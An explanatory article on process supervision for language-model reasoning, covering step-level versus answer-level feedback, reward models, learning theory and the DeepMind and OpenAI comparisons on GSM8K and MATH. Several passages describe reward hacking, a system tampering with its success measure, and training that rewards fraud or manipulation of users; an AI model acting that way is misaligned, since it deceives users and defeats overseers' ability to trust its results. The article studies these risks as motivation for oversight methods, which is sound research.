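# Checking the Steps: Process Supervision and Verifiable Reasoning Traces in Language Models

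## What are reasoning steps, and what does it mean to check them?

Process supervision is a way of training language models, or of choosing among their outputs, that judges the separate steps of a solution as well as the final answer. It applies to models that write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A step is any piece of the trace that someone can judge separately, such as a sentence, an equation or a command in a formal proof. The argument for checking steps is that a model, like a pupil, can reach the right answer by luck or by a bad method, and the answer alone won't reveal this. Whether checking steps makes language models more reliable is still disputed, partly because "good reasoning" can mean several different things.

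### How a model comes to write steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the input for the next computation. Once a model has written "4 pens cost 12", it computes everything later from text that includes the 12. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can do only a fixed depth of computation for a single token, so writing steps lets it work longer on a harder problem than it could if it had to answer at once.

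At first, users obtained traces by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now train models to produce them, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect problems with written-out solutions and adjust the model's parameters to make those solutions more probable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a format in which a pair of tags separates the trace from the answer. Because the model learns by imitating the examples, it also learns from any mistakes they contain.

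Reinforcement learning usually follows. Here the model generates its own solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of solutions to the same problem, each solution *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

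Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage Aᵢ sets the direction and strength of the update. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions reach the right answer and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When the reward depends only on the answer, every token in a solution receives the same advantage, regardless of how it contributed to the result.

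The Chinese company DeepSeek used this recipe to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model sampled 16 solutions per question and earned reward for a right answer and for putting its tags in the right places. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote between the tags. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Anyone who argues for checking steps has to account for this improvement without it.

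### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) set out this distinction for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first broad comparison of the two. In the formal definitions of *The Critical Horizon* (2026), the learner has the whole trace in both cases, but only process supervision labels each step as correct or not.

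GRPO can use either kind of feedback. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version in which each step gets a score and the algorithm normalizes the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step to the end. Training can then make some parts of a solution more likely and other parts less likely.

The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to judge the output of the first. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution reaches the right final answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term PRM is ambiguous, because some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct and others estimate the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer.

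A reward model can also be used without further training the model that writes the solutions. In best-of-N, that model produces N solutions to a problem and the system keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared ORMs and PRMs this way in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplying a PRM's step probabilities to get one score per solution. A good best-of-N result shows that a reward model can choose well among solutions, but it is not evidence that training the solution-writing model against that reward model would improve it.

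### One sum, three traces

A small problem illustrates the differences. A shop has 5 shelves. Pens cost 3 each and a notebook costs 5. Ana buys 4 pens and one notebook and pays with a 20 note. How much change does she get? The answer is 3, and all three traces below reach it.

| | Valid trace | Cancelling trace | Shelf trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Pens: 4 × 3 = 12 | Pens: 4 × 3 = 14 | Pens: 4 × 3 = 12 |
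| Line 2 | Add the notebook's price: 12 + 5 = 17 | Add the notebook's price: 14 + 5 = 17 | Add the 5 shelves: 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Line 3 | Change: 20 − 17 = 3 | Change: 20 − 17 = 3 | Change: 20 − 17 = 3 |
| Answer check | passes | passes | passes |
| Arithmetic check | passes | fails at lines 1 and 2 | passes |
| Check of quantities | passes | passes | fails at line 2 |

An answer check only compares the final 3 with a stored 3, so all three traces would earn the same advantage under outcome-only GRPO. An arithmetic check recomputes each equation and finds both errors in the cancelling trace, but it cannot distinguish the shelf trace from the valid one because their equations are identical. Telling those two apart requires knowing what each number stands for, which is possible here only because line 2 names the quantity. If the model had written only "12 + 5 = 17", the text would not show which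 5 it meant.

Checking units would also catch the step that uses the shelves, because a number of shelves can't be added to a sum of money. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ask a model to run several checks before it changes an answer, including checking units, rebuilding the equations and solving by an independent route. The answer still needs its own check even when the steps are checked. A trace that subtracted the notebook's price from the bill (12 − 5 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13) would use the right quantities and contain no false equation, so only the answer check, of the three in the table, would catch it.

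The usefulness of an arithmetic check depends on how often errors are arithmetic. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first error in model-written solutions to science and logic problems and classified it. Only 8.8% were errors of calculation, while 65.1% were errors of logic, meaning conclusions that did not follow from the available information. The mix varied widely by subject, with calculation errors making up 46.5% of the total in chemistry and none in deductive logic. School word problems would have a different mix again, but outside quantitative subjects a calculator would catch very few errors.

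Papers also disagree about what makes a single step correct, as the shop example shows. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a step as valid if it follows from the problem and the preceding steps, assuming those steps are right. By this definition, line 3 of the cancelling trace, 20 − 17 = 3, is valid. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and counted every step from that point on as incorrect, so the same line is incorrect. A PRM that predicts eventual success should give even the false equation "14 + 5 = 17" a high score, because it puts the solution back on course for the right answer. Two papers can therefore both report that a PRM judges steps well while measuring different abilities.

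### Four properties that people confuse

Ana's change distinguishes a right answer from a valid trace, one in which every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues reported two separate error rates: how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. They wanted the second rate because an easy automatic check misses such errors.

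Another property is whether the model relied on the trace, which Nwadike and colleagues call faithfulness. They propose testing it by altering a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. For example, we could replace the 12 in the valid trace with 13 and let the model continue. If it is using the trace, it should write 13 + 5 = 18 and give 2 as the change. If it still answers 3, the written step probably didn't produce the answer. This could happen, as Xiao and Zhu describe, if the model's internal computation settles on an answer before the trace reaches it.

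A model can rely on invalid steps, or write valid steps without relying on them. For example, a model that really did add the shelves would produce the shelf trace as an accurate record of a bad method, while one that had memorized the problem could write the valid trace without using it to reach the answer. The checks in the table test only the text, so a perfect score on all of them would not show how the model got to 3.

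The last of the four is usefulness in training. A trace is useful if training on it, or rewarding it, makes the model better at problems it has not seen before, and the only way to find out is to train the model and test it. The shelf trace suggests that validity matters for usefulness, because its method gives 2 in a shop with 6 shelves, and a model rewarded for it would learn something false about shops. But qualities that people want in a trace do not always improve performance. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, the traces became easier to read and the model performed slightly worse. Consistent language is different from validity, so this result does not show whether valid steps improve performance. That question needs evidence, especially because models can reach right answers after invalid steps.

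### Who or what does the checking

The checker may be a person, a trained model or a program.

People can judge any step they understand, in whatever form the model wrote it, but judging many steps takes a lot of work. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) describes the labeling work for process supervision as proportional to the number of problems, multiplied by the solutions per problem and the steps per solution. Outcome supervision needs only one stored answer per problem when the answer is unique. The answer 3 is enough to grade any solution to Ana's problem, while labeling the steps in just the three traces above could take nine judgments. Lightman and colleagues paid for about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, and limited the work by supervising each solution only as far as its first mistake.

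The labels are also noisy. In a sample of 116 items in *OVM*, pairs of human labelers agreed 88 to 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues gave every solution to three annotators and let those who disagreed read one another's reasons over two rounds. The team discarded about 15% of the solutions, and all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the rest. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong, even though trained annotators produced them carefully.

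Trained models are the obvious substitute for human labelers, and in the *OVM* sample GPT-4 agreed with the labelers almost as often as they agreed with one another. But these models can require a lot of computation. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that a million mathematics solutions averaged about 8.8 steps and 625 tokens, while one written critique from a judge model took about 1,920 tokens, roughly three times the length of a solution. An alternative is to have a model finish the solution eight times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer, which takes around 22,000 tokens per solution by the paper's formula. Once trained on such labels, a PRM needs much less computation to run because it can score all the steps in a single pass.

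Checking steps during use also adds to the cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the increase for a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software over dozens of actions. The total cost was 2.26 times that of the unchecked run when a small separate model checked every action, and 3.35 times when the agent's own model did. Whatever the budget, a PRM is a learned approximation. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that it can be biased or badly calibrated, and that it is open to reward hacking, in which the model under training raises its score without getting better at the task.

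Programs such as calculators, solvers and proof assistants check a step by applying a fixed procedure, so they give the same result every time. Rechecking a sum like Ana's takes almost no computation. Most of the work comes earlier, because somebody has to design a notation that the program can read and the model can write. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever a subject allows them and treat a judge's opinion as weaker evidence. Xiao and Zhu go further, calling the judgments of formal systems completely reliable and counting a step as verified if its code runs without error and produces a valid output. That standard is too generous, because a program is reliable only for the property it tests, and the line 12 + 5 runs without error whether the 5 is a price or a number of shelves. Some tasks also can't be put into a notation that a program can check. Xiao and Zhu give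 the examples of writing an essay and planning a trip, where the reasoning does not reduce to rules that a program could apply.

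## Why might feedback on steps teach more than feedback on answers?

A wrong answer at the end of a ten-line solution doesn't show which line contains the error, so outcome-only GRPO makes all ten lines less likely, even if nine of them were right. A step label locates the error. Step labels also expose bad methods that reach right answers, as in the shelf trace, which outcome supervision would reinforce. These are the usual reasons for labeling steps, and both assume that somebody could have checked the answer. Another set of arguments, from AI safety, concerns tasks whose answers nobody can check.

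### Supervising methods instead of results

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant, set out these arguments in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, developers optimize all the parts together for the final result and keep whatever works. In a process-based system, people divide the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part.

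Some important tasks have no outcome to train on, or have one that arrives decades too late. Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples include forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines, making policy and doing theoretical research. People can trust a result without having seen similar ones succeed, as engineers did when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that if developers can only train on outcomes, AI will improve fastest where feedback is quick, such as at keeping people watching videos, and lag at long-term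 decisions.

They also argue that outcome measures are proxies. A measure of success usually can't distinguish what is good from what merely seems good, and a sufficiently capable system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the task. Process supervision rewards a step because a supervisor endorses it in advance. If a system that gives business advice were trained on profits, the training would reinforce a fraud that made money. Under process supervision, a supervisor who understood the plan would reject it before anyone carried it out.

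This is more demanding than scoring the lines of a trace. A PRM that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer still judges steps by the outcome, so we should expect it to give a high score to a step that exploits a flaw in the answer check. And judging the written steps supervises the process only if the model relies on them. Ought's proposal addresses this by giving each component an understandable role and limiting the computation that people can't inspect. When a single network writes a trace, nothing guarantees that it relies on the written steps, and if the supervisor is also a trained model, reward hacking can recur at the level of steps.

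Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that optimizing a system end to end almost always improves any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. They suggest that an advanced process-based system could resist the pressure toward end-to-end optimization if one of its components rejected changes that made the components' roles less distinct. One reader replied that developers would have little reason to include such a component when removing it would improve their results. The success of outcome-only training in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is consistent with that objection. The objection concerns whether developers will choose process supervision and does not dispute its safety benefits.

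### How much a step checker saves in a search

Step feedback has its clearest advantage when a model must search for a solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time regardless of what came before, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Each attempt at a full solution then has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of success. A model that can check only its answers therefore needs an average of 1,024 attempts, or 10,240 generated steps. With a perfect step checker, the model can retry each step until the checker accepts it, which takes an average of two tries per step, or 20 generated steps in total.

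If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, finding a correct solution takes an average of *n*/*p*ⁿ step draws when it samples whole solutions, and *n*/*p* when each step is checked and redrawn until it is right. The difference is large only when *p*ⁿ is small. At 90% accuracy per step, a ten-step solution takes about 29 draws without a step checker and 11 with one. A 100-step solution takes about 3.8 million draws (38,000 whole attempts) without a step checker and 111 with one.

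These figures depend on several assumptions besides the perfect checker:

- Redrawing helps only if the draws are independent. A model that has misread the problem may write the same wrong step every time.
- Every accepted step must leave a route to the answer. Writing "4 × 3 = 12" over and over is valid and gets nowhere, so the checker has to judge progress as well as validity.
- A wrong step must be fatal. If errors can cancel, or the model can notice and repair them, whole solutions succeed more often than 1 time in 1,024.

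The same arithmetic applies to training. If GRPO samples 16 solutions to a problem and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, more than 98% of groups will contain no right answer. Every solution in such a group gets a reward of 0, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero already got some answers right at the start of its training. Its improvement is therefore compatible with the search argument, which implies that outcome supervision works poorly on problems a model almost never solves.

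### When totals are as informative as step rewards

A theoretical result appears to point the other way. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that has a fixed collection of solutions and sees each solution's total reward, but not the step rewards that add up to it. The learner wants a better policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next step in each state. The paper proves that, with adequate coverage, learning from the totals is statistically no harder than learning from the step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

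Coverage measures how well the data represent the situations a new policy would meet. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio, across all states and available steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a state to how often that step appears in that state in the data. A small *C* means good coverage. For example, a task might consist of ten yes-or-no choices, where each right choice earns a tenth of a point and earlier choices don't affect later states. If the choices in the data are random, a policy that always chooses correctly takes each right step twice as often as it appears in the data, so *C* is 2. For whole solutions the ratio is 1,024, because the policy always produces a sequence that makes up only 1 in 1,024 of the data.

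One might expect a learner that sees only totals to depend on the larger number. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

The error is the gap between the predicted and the true average reward of the new policy. *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions in the data, |*R*| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. For a given accuracy, *n* has to grow with *H*³, which increases eightfold when the number of steps doubles, whereas doubling the steps in the search example would square the 1,024.

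In the method behind the theorem, the learner fits a function that gives every step a reward, choosing the function whose summed rewards best match the observed totals. It then passes these rewards to an algorithm designed for process supervision. This could fail if errors in the fitted rewards cancel within each observed total, as the two false equations do in Ana's problem, but not when a new policy combines the steps differently.

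The proof rules this out using states that many solutions share. Suppose two beginnings, A and B, lead to the same state, and two endings, X and Y, are possible from there. If the fitted rewards give the right totals for AX, AY, BX and BY, the errors on A and B must be equal, and X and Y must both have the opposite error. For instance, if A and B are each 1 point too high and X and Y are each 1 point too low, all four totals are still right. States where the errors don't follow this pattern must be rare in the data, or the totals would not fit. Good coverage then makes them rare under the new policy too, and the argument extends through the solution one step at a time.

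As the example shows, the learner can predict how well a policy will do without learning the correct reward for any single step, so the theorem doesn't show how to locate errors from answers alone. It also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, which means both kinds of feedback describe the same goal. If annotators mark the shelf trace's second line as wrong but the answer check gives the trace full marks, the goals differ. The theorem then doesn't apply, so it doesn't refute the argument about lucky answers.

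### Why the theorem does not contradict the search example

The theorem compares two ways of labeling existing solutions, while the search example is about finding a good solution. A step checker used during search changes what the model produces, because it stops bad attempts early and continues from good ones.

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. In the search example, *C* becomes 1,024, and the theorem requires a correspondingly large collection. With only 100 random solutions, there is about a 9% chance that at least one is right, and if none is, all the totals are 0. Even with step labels, any algorithm that learns from a fixed collection needs, in the worst case, a number of solutions proportional to *C*. The two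 forms of supervision are equivalent here partly in the sense that both can require very many solutions.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data, and gives an algorithm that uses only outcomes. The number of attempts it needs is proportional to *H*³ and to coverability, which measures how well the best possible collection of data could cover every policy under consideration. This is within a factor of about *H* of what a standard algorithm that uses step rewards needs. But coverability can also be large, and for ten free binary choices recorded in full, it is again 1,024.

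Outcomes can substitute for step feedback under fairly broad conditions, but the equivalence can also fail completely. Chen and colleagues construct problems with only two steps, in which the reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as *d*² if it receives the reward for each step, but exponentially in *d* if it receives only the total. They also find that fitting a reward function and then exploring with it, which resembles the method that works on a fixed collection, can trap the learner in a region where it never gathers the data that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the value of each state together.

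### Turning outcomes into step rewards

If a model can finish a solution from any point and an automatic check can grade the result, developers can derive step rewards without labeling steps. Jia and colleagues prove that a suitable reward is the advantage function of any policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*V*(*s*) is the average final reward when the policy continues from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average when it takes step *a* first. The advantage is therefore the change in expected success that the step brings about. (GRPO's advantage also measures against a baseline, but for whole solutions.)

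In the search example, the chance of success is 1/1,024 at the start and 1/512 after a correct first step, so that step has an advantage of 1/1,024. A correct tenth step raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, so its advantage is 1/2. The advantages add up to 1 − 1/1,024 along a perfect solution and −1/1,024 along any failed one. Both sums are 1/1,024 less than the corresponding outcome rewards of 1 and 0, so the same policy maximizes the summed advantages and the outcome reward. This is why the result holds for any policy, even a weak one.

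Using *Q* as the step reward can go wrong, because it rewards the model repeatedly for being in a promising position. Suppose a problem has two routes and the current model picks each half the time. Route A succeeds 70% of the time whatever the model does next. Route B always succeeds if the second step is right, but the current model gets that step right only 20% of the time.

| | Route A | Route B, with the right second step |
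|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after step 1 (*Q*) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success after step 2 (*Q*) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Sum of *Q* | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Sum of advantages, from a starting chance of 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A model trained on the sum of *Q* would choose route A and fail 30% of the time, while one trained on advantages would learn route B. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using *Q* can be at least a third of the maximum reward, and they call the common practice of training on approximate *Q*-values theoretically incorrect. The problem arises when training adds up scores from different points in a solution. *Q* and the advantage rank alternative next steps from the same point in the same order.

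Advantages remove the need for step labels, but they still require extensive search. Estimating the first step's advantage of 1/1,024 would take thousands of completions, nearly all of them failures. A checker that can identify a correct first step from its content would need to evaluate that step only once.

### Learning from worked solutions

Showing a learner the steps can also make a task easier to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a trace as generated by one unknown function, applied repeatedly to add one token at a time until the *T*th token gives the answer. The learner knows a class of candidate functions. It trains on problems paired with either just their answers or the whole chain, and then has to predict the answers to new problems.

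The result depends on how flexible the class is, which is often measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Joshi and colleagues show that, with answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the VC dimension times *T*. With a VC dimension of 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, there are tasks on which any learner with fewer than 5,000 examples will probably get at least a quarter of new problems wrong. When the learner sees the chains, their bound on the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

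*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed even the logarithm. For any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of worked solutions needed has a bound that doesn't depend on the chain's length. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow with the chain's length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Worked solutions can therefore save a great deal of data on some tasks and almost none on others.

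Seeing the chain can also make learning computationally easier. Every visible token is a separate training example for the unknown function. A learner that sees only answers has to find a function whose unseen intermediate tokens lead to the right answer, and 20 hidden binary tokens allow about a million possible chains for each problem. Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can learn efficiently from chains if it can efficiently find a function that fits given next-token examples, but the same condition does not guarantee efficient learning from answers. Some tasks can therefore be feasible to learn with intermediate targets and infeasible without them, even when the answers contain enough information in principle.

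These results support training on correct worked solutions more directly than they support PRMs, because the learner sees correct steps but is never told whether its own steps are correct. Success in these results also depends only on the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the learner fails if any token in its chain differs from the correct one. Neither standard fits mathematics perfectly, since a theorem can have several valid proofs, and Hanneke and colleagues note that such cases need a measure that accepts more than one output.

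### Learning the checker

The search example assumed a perfect checker, but in most subjects developers would have to train the checker. *Verify to Amplify* analyzes how many mistakes a checker makes while it learns. In each round, the checker is given a problem and a trace, and it either identifies the first faulty step or accepts the whole trace. An expert then gives the correct verdict. The checker makes a soundness mistake if it accepts a faulty step and a completeness mistake if it rejects a correct one.

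In the ten-step search, accepting a wrong step can spoil everything after it, while rejecting a right one usually just means another draw. Suppose the checker accepts every right step but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. About 9% of accepted steps are then wrong, and only 39% of finished solutions are entirely right. If it instead rejects 10% of right steps and never accepts a wrong one, every finished solution is right and the search takes 22 draws on average instead of 20.

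Learning to check steps with perfect soundness can require many mistakes, however. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. If it follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, and *Verify to Amplify* proves that the total can reach 1,023.

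Between these extremes, allowing a few soundness mistakes (accepting bad steps) greatly reduces the total number of mistakes. By the paper's formula, a learner with 1,024 candidates can limit its total to 44 mistakes if it may accept one bad step, and to 18 if it may accept two. The trade-off depends on the subject. For some puzzles, a checker can learn the permitted moves by accepting only those it has already seen approved, and it loses nothing by being strict. For one infinite class of checkers, the learner cannot guarantee any finite limit on its mistakes unless it may accept a certain number of bad steps.

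The paper then uses the learned checker in a search like the one above. On most problems, the generator must have at least probability α of producing a correct next step after any correct beginning. On its own, such a generator might complete an *L*-step solution with probability only α^L. The combined system redraws each step until the checker accepts one, and answers "I don't know" if it accepts none within a fixed limit of tries. With α = 1/2, ten steps and a 1% allowance for unlucky draws, the limit is 14 tries per step. The checker's rate of soundness mistakes bounds how often the system produces an incorrect trace, while completeness mistakes mainly add to the "I don't know" answers. Several generators can also work together, as long as at least one is good enough at each step.

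This guarantee requires a perfect checker among the candidates and an expert who labels steps without error, but real step labels are noisy. The learner must also train on the situations its own checker creates. *Verify to Amplify* describes a generator that proposes good steps until the checker wrongly rejects one, after which it often proposes one particular bad step. Recordings made with a perfect checker never contain that wrongful rejection, so a learner trained only on them will almost never see the bad step. For the same number of training examples, such a learner must either reject good steps at a substantial constant rate or accept bad ones at a rate higher by a factor that grows with the VC dimension of the class of checkers.

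## What did the first direct comparisons find?

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback directly on school mathematics, where a program can grade the answers and people can judge the steps. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported that outcome and process supervision led to about the same number of right answers. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clear advantage for process supervision. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams supervised different models. In their main comparisons, the DeepMind team varied how they trained the solver, the model that writes the solutions, while the OpenAI team varied how they trained the reward model that chooses among them.

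### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The process-based solver learned by imitating the human-written solutions in the dataset. This is process supervision in a broad sense, since the solver sees correct steps but nobody judges the steps it writes. The outcome-based solver started from a prompt with five worked examples. In each of five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer.

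For each test problem, a solver again wrote 96 solutions. The final answer was either the most common one (majority voting) or the one whose solutions had the highest total score from an ORM or a PRM. Pairs of raters then looked for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model. The low end of each range in the table counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end counts those in which at least one did.

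| Solver's training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
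| Solutions the ORM ranked highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then steps the PRM ranked highest | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Imitating human solutions gave slightly fewer wrong answers than training on right answers, but it required written solutions of hundreds of tokens per problem, compared with one to four tokens for an answer.

The traces differed more. In one problem, a man wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The outcome-trained solver added these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracted 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number sold and subtracted it from 120, which gave 55, the correct shortfall. Like the trace in Ana's problem whose errors cancelled out, this solution would pass a check of the final answer.

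The paper's summary compares a trace error of 12.4%, the best result for a solver trained only on answers, with 3.8% for the solver trained and ranked with a PRM. Step labels explain only part of that difference. A solver that imitated human solutions and then trained on right answers had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM chose among its solutions, so the human solutions probably account for much of the improvement.

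The trace error rates are also very uncertain. Raters agreed on 87% of traces, but most traces were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. If an error counts only when both raters see it, the rates fall from 12.4% and 3.8% to 2.1% and 0.5%, or about four solutions and one solution in a sample of 200. If one rater is enough, they rise to 22.8% and 7.1%. The outcome-trained solver has the higher rate in both cases, but the size of the difference is hard to estimate.

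### How an ORM learned to judge steps

Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the team trained the solver on the solutions an ORM ranked highest instead of on every solution with a right answer. The ORM's training used only final answers, so this improvement needed no step labels.

The likely explanation is that an ORM has to predict whether a solution is right without seeing the stored answer. It could solve the problem internally, but spotting mistakes in the written steps is probably easier. An equation such as "4 × 3 = 14" usually leads to a wrong answer, so an ORM learns to give it a low score even in the rare solution where a second error cancels it. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time.

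According to the paper, this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. But if the outcome were a user's satisfaction rating, manipulating the user might raise it, and a model trained to predict ratings would learn to score manipulation highly.

The study could not show much difference between an ORM and a PRM. Its annotators labeled 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Because the dataset was so small, the team started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and made only small changes to them. With the same solver, using the PRM instead of the ORM lowered answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

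A system can also use a reward model's scores to decide when not to answer. With the PRM and the solver that imitated human solutions, refusing the 30% of problems with the lowest scores reduced the error rate from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those answered. The system would have got about 178 of every 300 refused problems right. An ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction with this solver, so the benefit did not depend on step labels. The reduction was only threefold for the outcome-trained solver, perhaps because scores are more informative when the steps behind right answers are usually valid.

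### OpenAI's comparison on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues collected far more step labels and used MATH, a harder dataset of high-school competition problems. They fine-tuned their main solver and reward models from GPT-4. In a talk on the study, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said the team recruited doctoral students in mathematics and physics as labelers. The labelers knew each problem's answer but had no reference solution. They marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that was a poor idea.

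The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels and covers 12,000 problems. The team mostly gave labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the latest PRM, because these necessarily contained a mistake the PRM had missed. A later experiment with small models suggested that choosing solutions this way makes labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. It also means that only 14.2% of the solutions in the full dataset reach the right answer, so PRM800K contains relatively few of the lucky answers that people often cite as the reason for checking steps.

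The main test used 500 problems that the team had kept out of training. The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each, and each method chose one. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for the majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. In one hand-picked example, a trigonometry problem, the solver succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. Only about two of the 1,860 solutions would have been right, too few to win a vote, but the PRM ranked a correct one first.

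The two reward models were trained on different data, so the comparison was not controlled. The ORM's training set was more than ten times as large as the PRM's and consisted of ordinary samples from the solver, which were not selected for convincing mistakes as the PRM's were.

### The same solutions with different labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Paying people to label these would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the labeler. Each set of solutions received three kinds of labels:

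- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label per solution, based on the final answer

The small models trained on step labels were best at choosing correct solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Among the models trained with one label per solution, those whose labels came from the large PRM did better than those trained on final answers, because final-answer labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman et al. attribute the remaining advantage of step labels to knowing where the mistake is, but suggest that much more outcome data might close that part of the gap.

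Step labels cost more than answer labels, so comparing the two on the same set of solutions does not compare them at equal cost. A developer with a limited budget would have to choose between step labels for a few solutions and answer labels for many.

The team also tested the large reward models on recent AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on recent AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. All of these exams were published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

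| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

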